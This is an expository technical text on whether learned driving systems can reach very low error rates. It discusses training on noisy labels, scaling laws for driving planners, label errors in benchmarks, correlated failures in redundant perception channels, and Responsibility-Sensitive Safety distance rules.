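Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler propose two ways to make FOL more robust. One is to train on a random sample small enough to contain no wrong labels. If $k$ of $m$ labels are wrong, a sample of $m/(100k)$ images will usually avoid them all. It will also contain a fair number of rare images if the full set has at least 4,600 rare images for every wrong label. This condition is so demanding that a set with one wrong label in 1,000 cannot meet it, because the set would need more rare images than it has images in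 total. The sample from such a set would also have only ten images.

The other way lets the learner ignore up to $K$ training examples of its choice and minimise the largest loss among the rest. To make the problem easier to solve, the learner may ignore examples partially, with the fractions adding up to at most $K$. But a correctly labelled rare image and a wrongly labelled image can look the same during training, since both keep a high loss. If the data contain 1,000 wrong labels and 100 images of people lying in the road, a learner with $K = 1{,}000$ could ignore all 100 of those images and keep some of the wrong labels. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler accept this limit and assume throughout that rare examples outnumber wrong labels.

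A person can often tell the two apart at a glance. The images with the most weight are most worth checking by hand, so a developer could use FOL to find them, correct any wrong labels, and continue training. It's feasible to check 10,000 images this way, but not a hundred million. This doesn't help with images that are ambiguous even to people, which will keep a high weight however often someone checks them.

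### Finding rare examples and making new ones

FOL can only draw from images already in the training set. Hard-example mining extends the same idea to unlabelled recordings. The developer searches the recordings for situations the detector is likely to get wrong, has people label them, and adds them to the training set.

The number of useful recordings limits this approach. The fleet of a thousand vehicles from the earlier example records about $10^{11}$ images a year. A situation that appears in one image in a billion would appear in about 100 of them, and if an encounter lasts three seconds, those 100 images come from only three or four encounters. Searching by the detector's uncertainty can miss even these, because a person whom the detector confidently labels "clear" gets the same kind of score as an empty road. To find such cases, the developer needs another signal, such as a lidar return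 from the same spot or a sudden manoeuvre by the driver.

Simulation can produce as many rare scenes as the developer wants, but only of things someone has thought to model. Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling how other road users behave create a gap between simulation and reality. Suppose a detector misses one in 100,000 simulated people lying in the road, but one real case in 1,000 looks unlike anything in the simulator and the detector always misses those cases. The real miss rate is then at least $10^{-3}$, and more simulated scenes of the same kind won't bring it below that.

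Once the images exist, the developer has to decide how much weight to give them. Extra weight on images of pedestrians makes the detector more cautious, because the loss then penalizes a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm. With a weight of 100, the detector minimizes expected loss by reporting a pedestrian whenever the probability of one exceeds about 1 per cent. When images are ambiguous, the vehicle would then brake for many shadows and bins. When the right answer is clear and the network can represent it, extra weight mainly affects how quickly training reaches that answer. On separable data, for instance, repeating an image does not change which linear classifier has the widest margin, so gradient descent still converges to the same one.

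Fang and colleagues, and Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, measured their gains on pictures of clothes and cropped faces, with error rates between about one in a thousand and more than one in two. Neither group tested whether similar gains are possible on road scenes when the rare situation makes up a millionth of the data and the permitted miss rate is one in 100,000.

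## How far do errors fall in practice?

Developers can measure how a model's error changes as they add training data. In published driving studies, several hundred times as much data has cut the average error of a planned path by between two fifths and two thirds. If a detector is wrong on 1 per cent of cases, its error rate would have to fall by a factor of a thousand to meet a target of $10^{-5}$. Measured errors tend to follow a regular curve, which developers can extend to estimate how much more data such a cut would take, but the curve may flatten long before the error rate reaches the target.

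### The power law

When engineers train one kind of model on larger and larger datasets, its error on new examples usually follows a power law with a floor:

$$E(n) = E_\infty + C\,n^{-a}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $C$ is a constant, and the exponent $a$ sets how quickly the error falls. The floor $E_\infty$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If the floor is zero, cutting the error by a factor of $k$ takes $k^{1/a}$ times as much data.

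| Exponent $a$ | Data needed to cut error tenfold | Data needed to go from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | $10^4$ times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | $10^8$ times |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | $10^{16}$ times |
| 0.188 | 200,000 times | $2 \times 10^{21}$ times |

The exponents 1 and 0.5 match the two classical rates for sample complexity, and 0.188 comes from a study of driving.

A floor makes some targets unreachable. Suppose a detector has an error of 1 per cent after a million images, the floor is 0.1 per cent, and $a = 0.5$. Reaching 0.2 per cent takes 81 million images, reaching 0.11 per cent takes 8.1 billion, and no number of images is enough for 0.1 per cent.

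Model size works in much the same way. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, write the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training examples as

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

The three terms correspond roughly to the irreducible, approximation and estimation parts of the true error. If the model's size stays fixed while the data grow, the loss levels off at $E + A/N^\alpha$, so part of an apparent floor may be approximation error.

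### Three driving studies

Researchers at three companies have measured how planners improve with scale. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2024) worked with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and trained a planner on camera images and lidar. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2025) used a simpler planner, with one front camera in most experiments. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo gave their models the output of a perception system instead of images.

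All three groups measured open-loop error, the distance between the path a model plans and the path a human driver took in a recording. They also measured closed-loop performance, in which the model drives in a simulator and its actions affect what happens next.

| Study | Range | Open-loop error | Closed-loop performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations (30,000 hours) | $a = 0.188$, no floor fitted | no power law; safety gains slow between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations |
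| Naumann and colleagues | 16 to 8,192 hours | $a = 0.396$, floor at 54% of the 16-hour error | no gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 84 models, a little over a hundredfold range of computing, 447,000 hours of data | falls with computing, towards a floor | failures fall along a similar curve |

On the curve that Zheng and colleagues fitted, 400 times as much data reduces the error to about a third. In the NVIDIA study by Naumann and colleagues, increasing the data 512-fold, to 8,192 hours of driving, reduced the error at the end of a three-second path by about 42 per cent, to 0.912 metres. They estimate that reducing that error by 1 per cent would take another 4,000 hours, 3 per cent another 29,000, and 5 per cent another 273,000. On their fitted curve, no amount of extra data would reduce it by more than 6.6 per cent.

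Harm could keep falling after open-loop error reaches its floor, because several different paths can be equally safe. Baniodeh and colleagues consider whether this variety explains the floor they found, but they think it more likely comes from the limited size of the dataset, overlap between training examples, and the basic perception features the models received. If so, better data might lower it.

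*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on the planner that Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested, reports an even flatter curve. A small version of the model had an error of 0.880 metres after training on 500,000 video clips and 0.874 metres after training on 2 million. This probably understates the value of more data, because both runs had the same number of training steps, so the model saw each clip in the larger set less often.

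### Letting the model drive

The NVIDIA planners drove two simulated motorway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay on the road. Their average distance before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 kilometre. At 100 km/h, that is one failure every 36 seconds, which is about a billion times more frequent than $10^{-7}$ per hour. These were simple research models in simulated surroundings, so the figure is weak evidence about commercial vehicles. But the planners' open-loop error kept falling long after their driving had stopped improving.

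Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the gap to covariate shift. A small steering error takes the car to a position that human drivers rarely get into, so the planner has few training examples of it and makes a larger error next. More recordings of good driving add few examples of recovering from such positions.

Waymo's result is more encouraging because the number of failed simulations kept falling as the models grew. A simulation counted as failed if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The count therefore can't be converted into collisions per hour, and the test scenarios were chosen to be interesting rather than typical.

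Waymo's planners kept improving when the others stalled, possibly because they did not use camera images and so had no trouble with simulated ones. It may also have helped that Waymo enlarged the model and the dataset together. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop results because they compared models of different designs. This doesn't explain the results of the two other studies in the table, which also varied the amount of data for a single design.

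Planner design can greatly affect driving success with little change in open-loop error. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compressed the map-like representation that their planner receives from its cameras. The planner's success rate on 220 short simulated routes rose from 36 to 57 per cent, while its average path error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. The researchers suspect that the uncompressed version had memorised irrelevant landmarks, which would hardly affect the average error but would cause serious failures in particular places. In a survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that open-loop distances alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

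Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, measured collisions in a simulator, using recorded nine-second scenes without traffic lights. A planner trained to imitate human drivers improved little beyond about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. A planner trained by reinforcement learning had far lower collision and off-road rates with at most 10,000 scenes, because it could practise in the simulator and learn from its own mistakes. But when the researchers examined the planners' internal signals during near-collisions, they found that the planners often detected the dangerous vehicle too late.

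Planners can practice in simulation almost without limit, but their performance still plateaus. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) found that planners trained among copies of themselves outperformed those trained only by imitation after 10 million steps, and kept improving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) extended this kind of training to $10^{11}$ steps. The resulting planners had few or almost no collisions in traffic that drove like them, but did much worse among cars that followed a standard rule for keeping their distance, and more steps did not close the gap. Liu and Feng's warning about simulated road users applies here, because real traffic follows neither pattern exactly.

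### Extrapolating over six orders of magnitude

Fits over two or three orders of magnitude cannot support an extrapolation over six, since curves that look the same in the measured range can end up far apart. For example, let $x$ be the amount of data relative to the smallest training set, and compare

$$0.1\,x^{-0.481} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.001 + 0.099\,x^{-0.5}.$$

Between $x = 1$ and $x = 100$, both curves fall from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent and never differ by more than 3 per cent of their value. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide a difference that small. At $x = 10^8$, the first curve has reached $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, while the second has levelled off at $10^{-3}$, about 70 times higher.

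Short extrapolations have a mixed record. The best recent example is in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), where a curve fitted to more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving video predicted the loss of a model eight times larger than any of those models to within 3.6 per cent. Naumann and colleagues were less successful. Using training sets of up to 2,048 hours, they predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, they predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure. Both studies extrapolated by a factor of less than ten, whereas going from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ at $a = 0.5$ takes a factor of $10^8$.

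Baniodeh and colleagues warn against calling their distance and closed-loop results a law. A parabola fitted their open-loop distances better than a power law did, and they say that establishing a power law would take many more orders of magnitude of computing. For language models, they cite a power law that holds over seven orders of magnitude.

Computing would become a problem too. In Waymo's study, the best use of a computing budget $C$ was to grow the dataset roughly as $C^{0.44}$ and the model as $C^{0.63}$. If these relations continued to hold, $10^8$ times as much data would require about $10^{18}$ times as much computing and a model more than $10^{11}$ times larger, which no vehicle could run.

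As during training, the average hides what happens in rarer situations. About 92 per cent of the NVIDIA data shows cars keeping to their lane, so the overall curve mostly describes lane keeping. Lane changes, which make up 3 per cent of the data, have a smaller exponent (0.348 instead of 0.413) and a higher floor relative to their starting error.

### Wrong labels in the test set

The datasets used to measure error contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined ten widely used test sets, using an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and people to check them. It estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average. Correcting them did not change which models ranked highest, so the labels were good enough for comparing models at the error rates of the time, but not for confirming that a model's error rate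 is very small.

Suppose a share $\eta$ of the test labels is wrong, the detector's true error on the test images is $e$, and its answers differ from the labels on a share $m$ of the images. Since the answer is either "pedestrian" or "clear",

$$|e - \eta| \le m \le e + \eta.$$

If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong, a perfect detector gets a measured error of 1 per cent. But a detector with that measured error could have a true error anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. A detector that agreed with every label would have a measured error of zero but be wrong on 1 per cent of images. This could happen if labellers tend to overlook people in dark coats and the detector has learned from labels with the same fault.

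Even if the detector's mistakes were independent of the labellers', a target of $10^{-5}$ would be nearly impossible to check this way. The measured error would be 1.00098 per cent for a detector exactly on target and 1 per cent for a perfect one. The developer would need about a hundred million images for that difference to match the random variation in the count, and would also have to know the share of wrong labels to within one in 100,000.

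The error rate of labels in driving data can be much higher than 1 per cent. KITTI is a public dataset of street scenes that has been a standard test for detectors for more than a decade. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared its pedestrian labels with a new, carefully checked set and found that at least 18 per cent were missing or inaccurate. Many of these errors would not matter for braking, since a box drawn slightly too far to the left still marks a pedestrian. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that the count also depends on thresholds, such as how much two boxes must overlap for a label to count as misaligned instead of missing. *AutoVDC* (2025), which used an automated search, reports only 39 clearly wrong annotations in the KITTI test set. Some were boxes around objects almost completely hidden behind other objects.

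Cleaning the labels helps, but slowly. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, up to 66 per cent of label errors escaped detection. If each round of checking found 34 per cent of the remaining errors, it would take 17 rounds to cut the error rate from 1 per cent to $10^{-5}$, and the last errors would presumably be the hardest to find. Careless annotators can also introduce more errors than they remove, according to the same paper. Careful labelling is expensive. According to *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024), labelling nuScenes, another public dataset, took 7,937 hours and cost 100,000 dollars. nuScenes covers about 15 hours of driving, so each hour of driving took more than 500 hours to label.

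A planner that imitates recorded drivers needs no hand-drawn labels because it treats the driver's own path as the right answer, so every mistake the driver makes becomes a wrong label. Partly for this reason, Waymo used only recordings of its trained safety drivers, which probably reduces such errors without eliminating them.

### What decades of work achieve on simple images

Classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST is one of the easiest tasks in image recognition, because each image is small and grey and shows one centred digit, so there are only ten classes. In 1998, the best networks misclassified about 0.7 per cent of the 10,000 test images. The lowest published error rates are now between 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, or 10 to 20 images. Thousands of researchers have thus cut the error rate by a factor of about five in more than 25 years.

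The best networks still misclassify about 0.5 per cent of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars and frogs, even after training on hundreds of millions of other images.

These figures don't rule out smaller errors. The training sets contain only 60,000 and 50,000 images, and a developer could collect far more. Some of the MNIST digits that models still misclassify are so badly written that people disagree about them, and with 10,000 test images, the smallest measurable nonzero error is $10^{-4}$. Still, nobody has demonstrated an error near $10^{-5}$ on either set, and images of streets at night are much harder to interpret than centred digits.

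### Bending the curve

Developers can get more from the same data in several ways, the simplest of which is to use a larger model. Naumann and colleagues replaced their image network with one about twice the size. Their planner then needed 63 per cent less data to reach the same error, about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. For lane changes, it needed 78 per cent less.

Choosing which data to train on also reduces error. Zheng and colleagues kept the total amount of training data constant and increased the share that came from two kinds of difficult lane change and merge. Doubling these examples reduced the planner's error in those situations by 10 to 17 per cent, and quadrupling them reduced it by 23 to 33 per cent. This took only hundreds or thousands of extra demonstrations, whereas expanding the whole dataset would have taken millions. But each doubling was not much more effective than doubling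 the whole dataset, since the improvements correspond to an exponent between about 0.15 and 0.29, compared with 0.188 overall.

Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, automate the choice. They divide the available clips into groups, for instance by city, and train a few small models to estimate how much each group would raise the planner's score. The estimated gain from $n$ clips of one group is

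$$a\,(1 - e^{-n/\tau}),$$

where $a$ is now the largest gain the group can offer and $\tau$ sets how soon it runs out. After $3\tau$ clips, 95 per cent of the gain is gone. The method then keeps adding clips from whichever group currently promises most. It matched the score from the full dataset with 42 per cent fewer clips, and in some comparisons it needed about 80 per cent less data than other selection methods. The score measures how well a planner follows a set of driving rules on average, so these savings may not extend to very rare failures.

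Another source of cheap data is other people's driving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users and tested them on the path of the Waymo car. Ten miles of observed driving helped about as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by the Waymo car itself. All the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere might help less. Holtz and colleagues found that additional data helped diffusion planners, which generate a path by gradually removing noise from a random one, more than planners that output a single path directly.

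These savings are valuable to a company that pays for every hour of driving, but they are small compared with the increase in data required. Saving 63 per cent is equivalent to having 2.7 times as much data, and saving 80 per cent to having 5 times as much. Even if the two savings could be fully combined, they would only reduce a requirement of $10^8$ times as much data to about 7 million times as much.

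Improving the exponent of the power law would reduce errors far more than shifting the curve. Dimlioglu and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the best possible data selection can do this, but it requires knowing which examples are informative. None of the driving studies has demonstrated such an improvement over a wide range.

### How much data developers say they need

In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe driving without supervision. He was replying to a discussion of whether NVIDIA could catch up with Tesla, according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). The trade site TeslaMagz reports that he had earlier put the threshold for broad regulatory approval at about 6 billion miles.

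Tesla's fleet passed the new threshold within months. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that cars using the company's supervised driving system were covering about 29 million miles a day by late April, double the rate at the start of the year. Carscoops put the total at 10.03 billion miles, including 3.7 billion in cities, and wrote that an unsupervised version still did not seem close.

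Musk's post gave no error rate and no calculation, so nobody can check its claim about how many miles are enough. The fleet total also counts miles driven with the system switched on, which may differ considerably from the miles in the training set. If the error follows the power law with no floor, going from 6 to 10 billion miles would lower it by 9 per cent at $a = 0.188$ and by 18 per cent at $a = 0.4$. Ten billion miles is about 1,800 times the 5.6 million in Waymo's scaling study, and that much more data would divide the error by 4 or by 20 at the same two exponents.

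Counting situations gives a similar impression. At 30 miles an hour on average, 10 billion miles take about 330 million hours. If someone steps out in front of a car once in 100 hours, as in the earlier example, the fleet would have met about 3.3 million such situations. In the worst case, a model of VC dimension 1,000 provably needs at least close to that many examples to learn to miss no more than one in 100,000. By the usual realizable rate, it would need roughly 30 times as many. For a situation a thousand times rarer, such as a person lying in the road, the fleet would have about 3,300 examples.

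## Can several imperfect components meet the target together?

A detector that misses one critical situation in 10,000 falls far short of a target of one in 100 million. Two such detectors would meet that target together if their mistakes were independent, because both would miss the same situation only once in 100 million. A developer could then combine several mediocre models instead of training a single model to meet the target alone. But trained networks tend to fail on the same inputs, and even a weak tendency to do so removes most of the gain.

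### The case for separate modules

An end-to-end system is one network that turns sensor signals directly into steering and braking. A modular system has separate components that find vehicles, find lanes and choose a manoeuvre, and engineers train or hand-write each one separately. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argued that the end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than the modular one. Both worked at Mobileye, which supplies modular driver-assistance systems.

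The argument starts with the number of examples needed to check a finished end-to-end system against a target error rate of $\epsilon$, which is on the order of $1/\epsilon$. Training the system takes even more examples, according to the PAC rates.

A module's failure, by contrast, often requires several things to go wrong at once. The car hits another vehicle only if the detector misses it (event $z_1$) while it is in a dangerous position (event $z_2$), so the probability of this failure $g$ is

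$$P[g] = P[z_2]\,P[z_1 \mid z_2].$$

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector misses vehicles in dangerous positions no more often than other vehicles. They argue that dangerous vehicles are close and therefore easy to see, and that unusual vehicles are more likely to be at the roadside than directly ahead. If a radar also watches the road, it has to miss the vehicle too. In general, suppose a failure requires $T$ events, and each is at most $c$ times as likely when the earlier ones have happened as it is overall. Then

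$$P[g] \le c^T \prod_{t=1}^{T} P[z_t].$$

With three events of probability $10^{-6}$ and $c = 1.1$, the bound is about $1.3 \times 10^{-18}$.

The developer never has to observe anything so rare, because each event is common enough to measure separately. If event $t$ occurs in a share $\hat p_t$ of $m$ random examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $T$ events satisfy

$$P[z_t] \le \hat p_t + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat p_t \ln(T/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{4\ln(T/\delta)}{m}.$$

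Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 100 of a million vehicles. With $\delta = 0.01$, each has a miss rate of at most $1.5 \times 10^{-4}$. With $c = 1.1$, both miss the same vehicle at most $2.9 \times 10^{-8}$ of the time, a bound too small to establish directly from a million examples.

For the whole vehicle, the paper adds up the modules' failure probabilities, doubles the sum, and adds the probability that the vehicle fails although every module works. A union bound gives the same result without the doubling. The paper assumes that the last probability is close to zero and gives a sudden tyre explosion as an example. But this probability also covers every hazard for which nobody built a module, such as a flooded underpass, and showing that these hazards are rarer than $10^{-8}$ again takes on the order of $10^8$ examples.

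The value of $c$ matters even more. If the camera misses one vehicle in 10,000 overall but one in 100 of those the radar misses, then $c$ is 100 and the joint miss rate is $10^{-6}$. Dangerous objects can also be hard to see. For example, a child who runs out from behind a parked van is most dangerous while still half hidden.

The argument depends more on failures being independent than on the system being modular. Two end-to-end networks would benefit in the same way if they rarely failed together and the vehicle braked whenever either one signaled it to.

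### What splitting saves in training

Recent work on models that generate text step by step finds a more modest saving. These models apply the same learned step $T$ times, and only the final output has to be right. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that when the training data show every intermediate step, the number of examples required does not grow with $T$, provided the class of possible steps has a finite VC dimension. Without the intermediate steps, it can grow in proportion to $T$. According to *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026), a learner that sees only final answers may need at least on the order of

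$$\frac{dT + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

examples, where $d$ is a measure of the flexibility of a single step. A ten-step task could therefore take ten times as much data end to end. That is a useful saving, but both approaches still need a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon$, so intermediate labels alone would not bring an error of $10^{-8}$ within reach.

Splitting a task can also make it harder to learn. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a class of steps that takes many examples to learn, although applying a step twice gives the same answer whichever step it is, so the end-to-end task needs no examples. Similarly, a planner that has to stop for anything large in its lane need not learn to tell a bin from a dog. None of these papers studies driving, where the modules differ instead of repeating a single step.

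Developers of learned planners object mainly to the engineering effort hand-built modules require. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) write that engineers of a rule-based planner must design new cost terms or re-tune old ones for each driving scenario. They say this scales poorly to new places, whereas a learned planner improves with more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves acknowledge that end-to-end training needs no labels for individual modules.

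Many systems lie between the two extremes. Vitelli and colleagues, at Toyota's Woven Planet, gave a learned planner the output of a separate perception system, and the planners in Waymo's scaling study also received perception output instead of images. Tesla's chief executive, by contrast, has expressed the requirement for safe driving as a number of training miles.

A 2022 Mobileye release, *Mobileye AVs now driving with full sensing suite* (Automotive World), describes vehicles with two subsystems that back each other up, one using only cameras and the other using lidar and radar. Mobileye planned robotaxi services in Germany and Israel for later that year. In 2026, Shashua said the company was "very close to taking out the driver" and expected a first commercial launch in Florida by the end of the year, according to Globes' *Only Tesla and Mobileye have both autonomous vehicles and robots*.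 Mobileye also plans to run about 100 of its own robotaxis in an American city from 2027, according to CNA's *Self-driving tech supplier Mobileye plans US robotaxi service next year* (2026). These launch dates don't show how often the two subsystems fail together, which is what the argument about examples depends on.

### How correlation undoes redundancy

Suppose two channels each fail with probability $p$, and let $r$ be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The probability that both fail is

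$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 0$, the probability that both channels fail is $10^{-8}$. With $r = 0.01$, it is about $10^{-6}$, a hundred times higher. The increase is this large because, once one channel has failed, the other fails with probability $p + r(1-p)$ (the formula divided by $p$), which is close to $r$ when $p$ is small. With a correlation of 0.01, each channel therefore repeats about one in 100 of the other's failures, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent.

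| Correlation $r$ | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | $2.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 99 times |
| 0.1 | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10 times |
| 0.6 | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1.7 times |

The 2016 assumption is demanding under the same formula. For two channels, $c = 1 + r(1-p)/p$, so more reliable channels must be closer to independent to keep $c = 1.1$. The required correlation is about $10^{-5}$ when $p = 10^{-4}$ and $10^{-7}$ when $p = 10^{-6}$.

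Two channels' errors can be correlated just because both channels do worse in the same conditions. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a person in heavy fog, each channel independently misses a tenth of these people, and neither misses anyone in clear air. Each channel then has a miss rate of $10^{-4}$, but both miss the same person in a hundredth of the foggy images, or $10^{-5}$ of all images. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.1.

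Conventional software has the same problem. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million random tests on 27 programs that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A vehicle with redundant channels also needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. Suppose two independent channels each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and raise a false alarm in one clear situation in 10,000. Braking whenever either channel reports someone cuts the miss rate to $10^{-8}$ but doubles the false alarms. Adding a third channel and taking a majority vote makes both rates about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, but only if the third channel is as independent as the other two.

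### Networks that fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, estimated how far redundancy could reduce the amount of testing needed. On their most favourable assumptions, testing a perception system directly takes 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent networks would need 52 million, even with a separate test set for each, and three would need 1.5 million. If the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.01, however, two networks still need about 37 billion.

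Proving that the correlation is low enough takes as much testing as the test it was meant to replace. Two independent channels with $p = 10^{-4}$ fail together once in 100 million cases. A test of ten million cases will probably contain no joint failure whether the correlation $r$ is 0 or $10^{-4}$. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that ruling out a correlation as large as $p$ takes at least $3/p^2$ cases, or 300 million here. Comparing the two channels' answers doesn't avoid this, because the channels also agree when both miss the same pedestrian.

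To measure how correlated the errors of real networks are, researchers trained pairs of small image classifiers on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters, and on CIFAR-10. When both networks in a pair had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 on EMNIST and about 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered it to 0.58 and 0.65. Using a different architecture or a different way of choosing the starting parameters made almost no difference, although the architectures differed by only one layer.

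They then tried to reduce the correlation between the two networks' errors by adding a penalty to the loss whenever one network leaned towards the other's wrong answer. On letters, a moderate penalty brought the correlation down to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point from 93.5 per cent. A very strong penalty pushed the correlation below 0.3, but largely by making the networks worse, as their average accuracy fell from 91 to about 72 per cent.

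Giving each network a different view of the same object helped more. Five networks each saw three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation between their errors was about 0.24. Individually they were 70 to 82 per cent accurate, and all five were wrong on about 3 per cent of the digits. That is still about 30 times the rate for independent networks with the same accuracies, which would all have been wrong on about 0.09 per cent. Five networks that saw the same image of a letter were all wrong about 4 per cent of the time, compared with roughly six in a million for independent networks of the same accuracy.

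Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that correlations like these would reduce the test data needed by at most a factor of ten, which would still leave 150 billion images. They caution that the result doesn't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically much more than two views of a digit do. The classifiers were also wrong on 8 to 34 per cent of inputs, and the correlation could be quite different between channels that fail once in 10,000 cases. It could be higher if the remaining failures are the ones that no method handles well.

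### Recent measurements

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) compared a wider range of methods on CIFAR-10. The errors of two convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of simpler models such as logistic regression. Combining very different methods may therefore help, if the developer can find two that are both accurate. The researchers trained all the models on only 2,000 images and did not try to make them accurate.

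The errors of more accurate models may be harder to keep independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. If the same held for detectors, improving both channels might barely reduce their joint failure rate. If each channel fails at a rate of $p = 10^{-3}$ and the correlation between failures is $r = 0.01$, the joint failure rate is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. If each channel became ten times better but the correlation rose to 0.1, the joint rate would still be $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$.

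Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence either. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations describe the size of forecast errors, not rare failures, so they can't be used in the formula above. They are still a reason for caution when developers want one large pretrained model to check a planner built on another.

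Sensors that rely on different physics can fail separately, as when sunlight blinds a camera but not a radar. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes faults that this does not prevent. Software can freeze or delay the data before the vehicle combines it, and a calibration fault can shift the position of everything a sensor reports while each sensor still appears to work normally. *MSC-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods that combine sensors, six for detection and four for mapping, against 16 kinds of disturbance, and found them particularly vulnerable when two sources were disturbed at once. To use the formula, a developer still needs a value of $r$ for the actual sensors, roads and weather.

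### Rules around a learned planner

Another way to combine components is to let a learned planner propose a path and have simpler software check it. The software only has to detect certain bad decisions, not drive well itself.

| Protection | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-distance rules | a path too close to a known road user | unseen objects, behaviour outside the assumed limits |
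| Fallback planner | a path that is illegal, physically impossible or likely to cause a collision | unseen objects, wrong predictions of how others will move |
| Uncertainty monitor | cases in which the network is unsure | confident mistakes |

The best-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns five common-sense principles into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, the safe distance is

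$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers during its response time $\rho$ if it happens to be accelerating at $a$. The third is its braking distance if it then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, and the last is the stopping distance of the front car if it brakes as hard as $b_{\max}$.

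Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared. The safe distance is 79 metres. A car that keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car in front, however badly its planner drives otherwise. The proof needs no driving data, but it assumes that the front car stays within the given limits. If that car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 90 metres. If it could stop instantly, as in a crash, the distance would be 135 metres, and keeping such gaps everywhere would make normal traffic impossible. The paper therefore proposes that regulators set these limits.

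RSS guarantees that the car won't be to blame for a collision, which is weaker than a guarantee that nobody gets hurt. A car can follow the rules and still kill a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. That death still counts toward a limit on deaths per hour.

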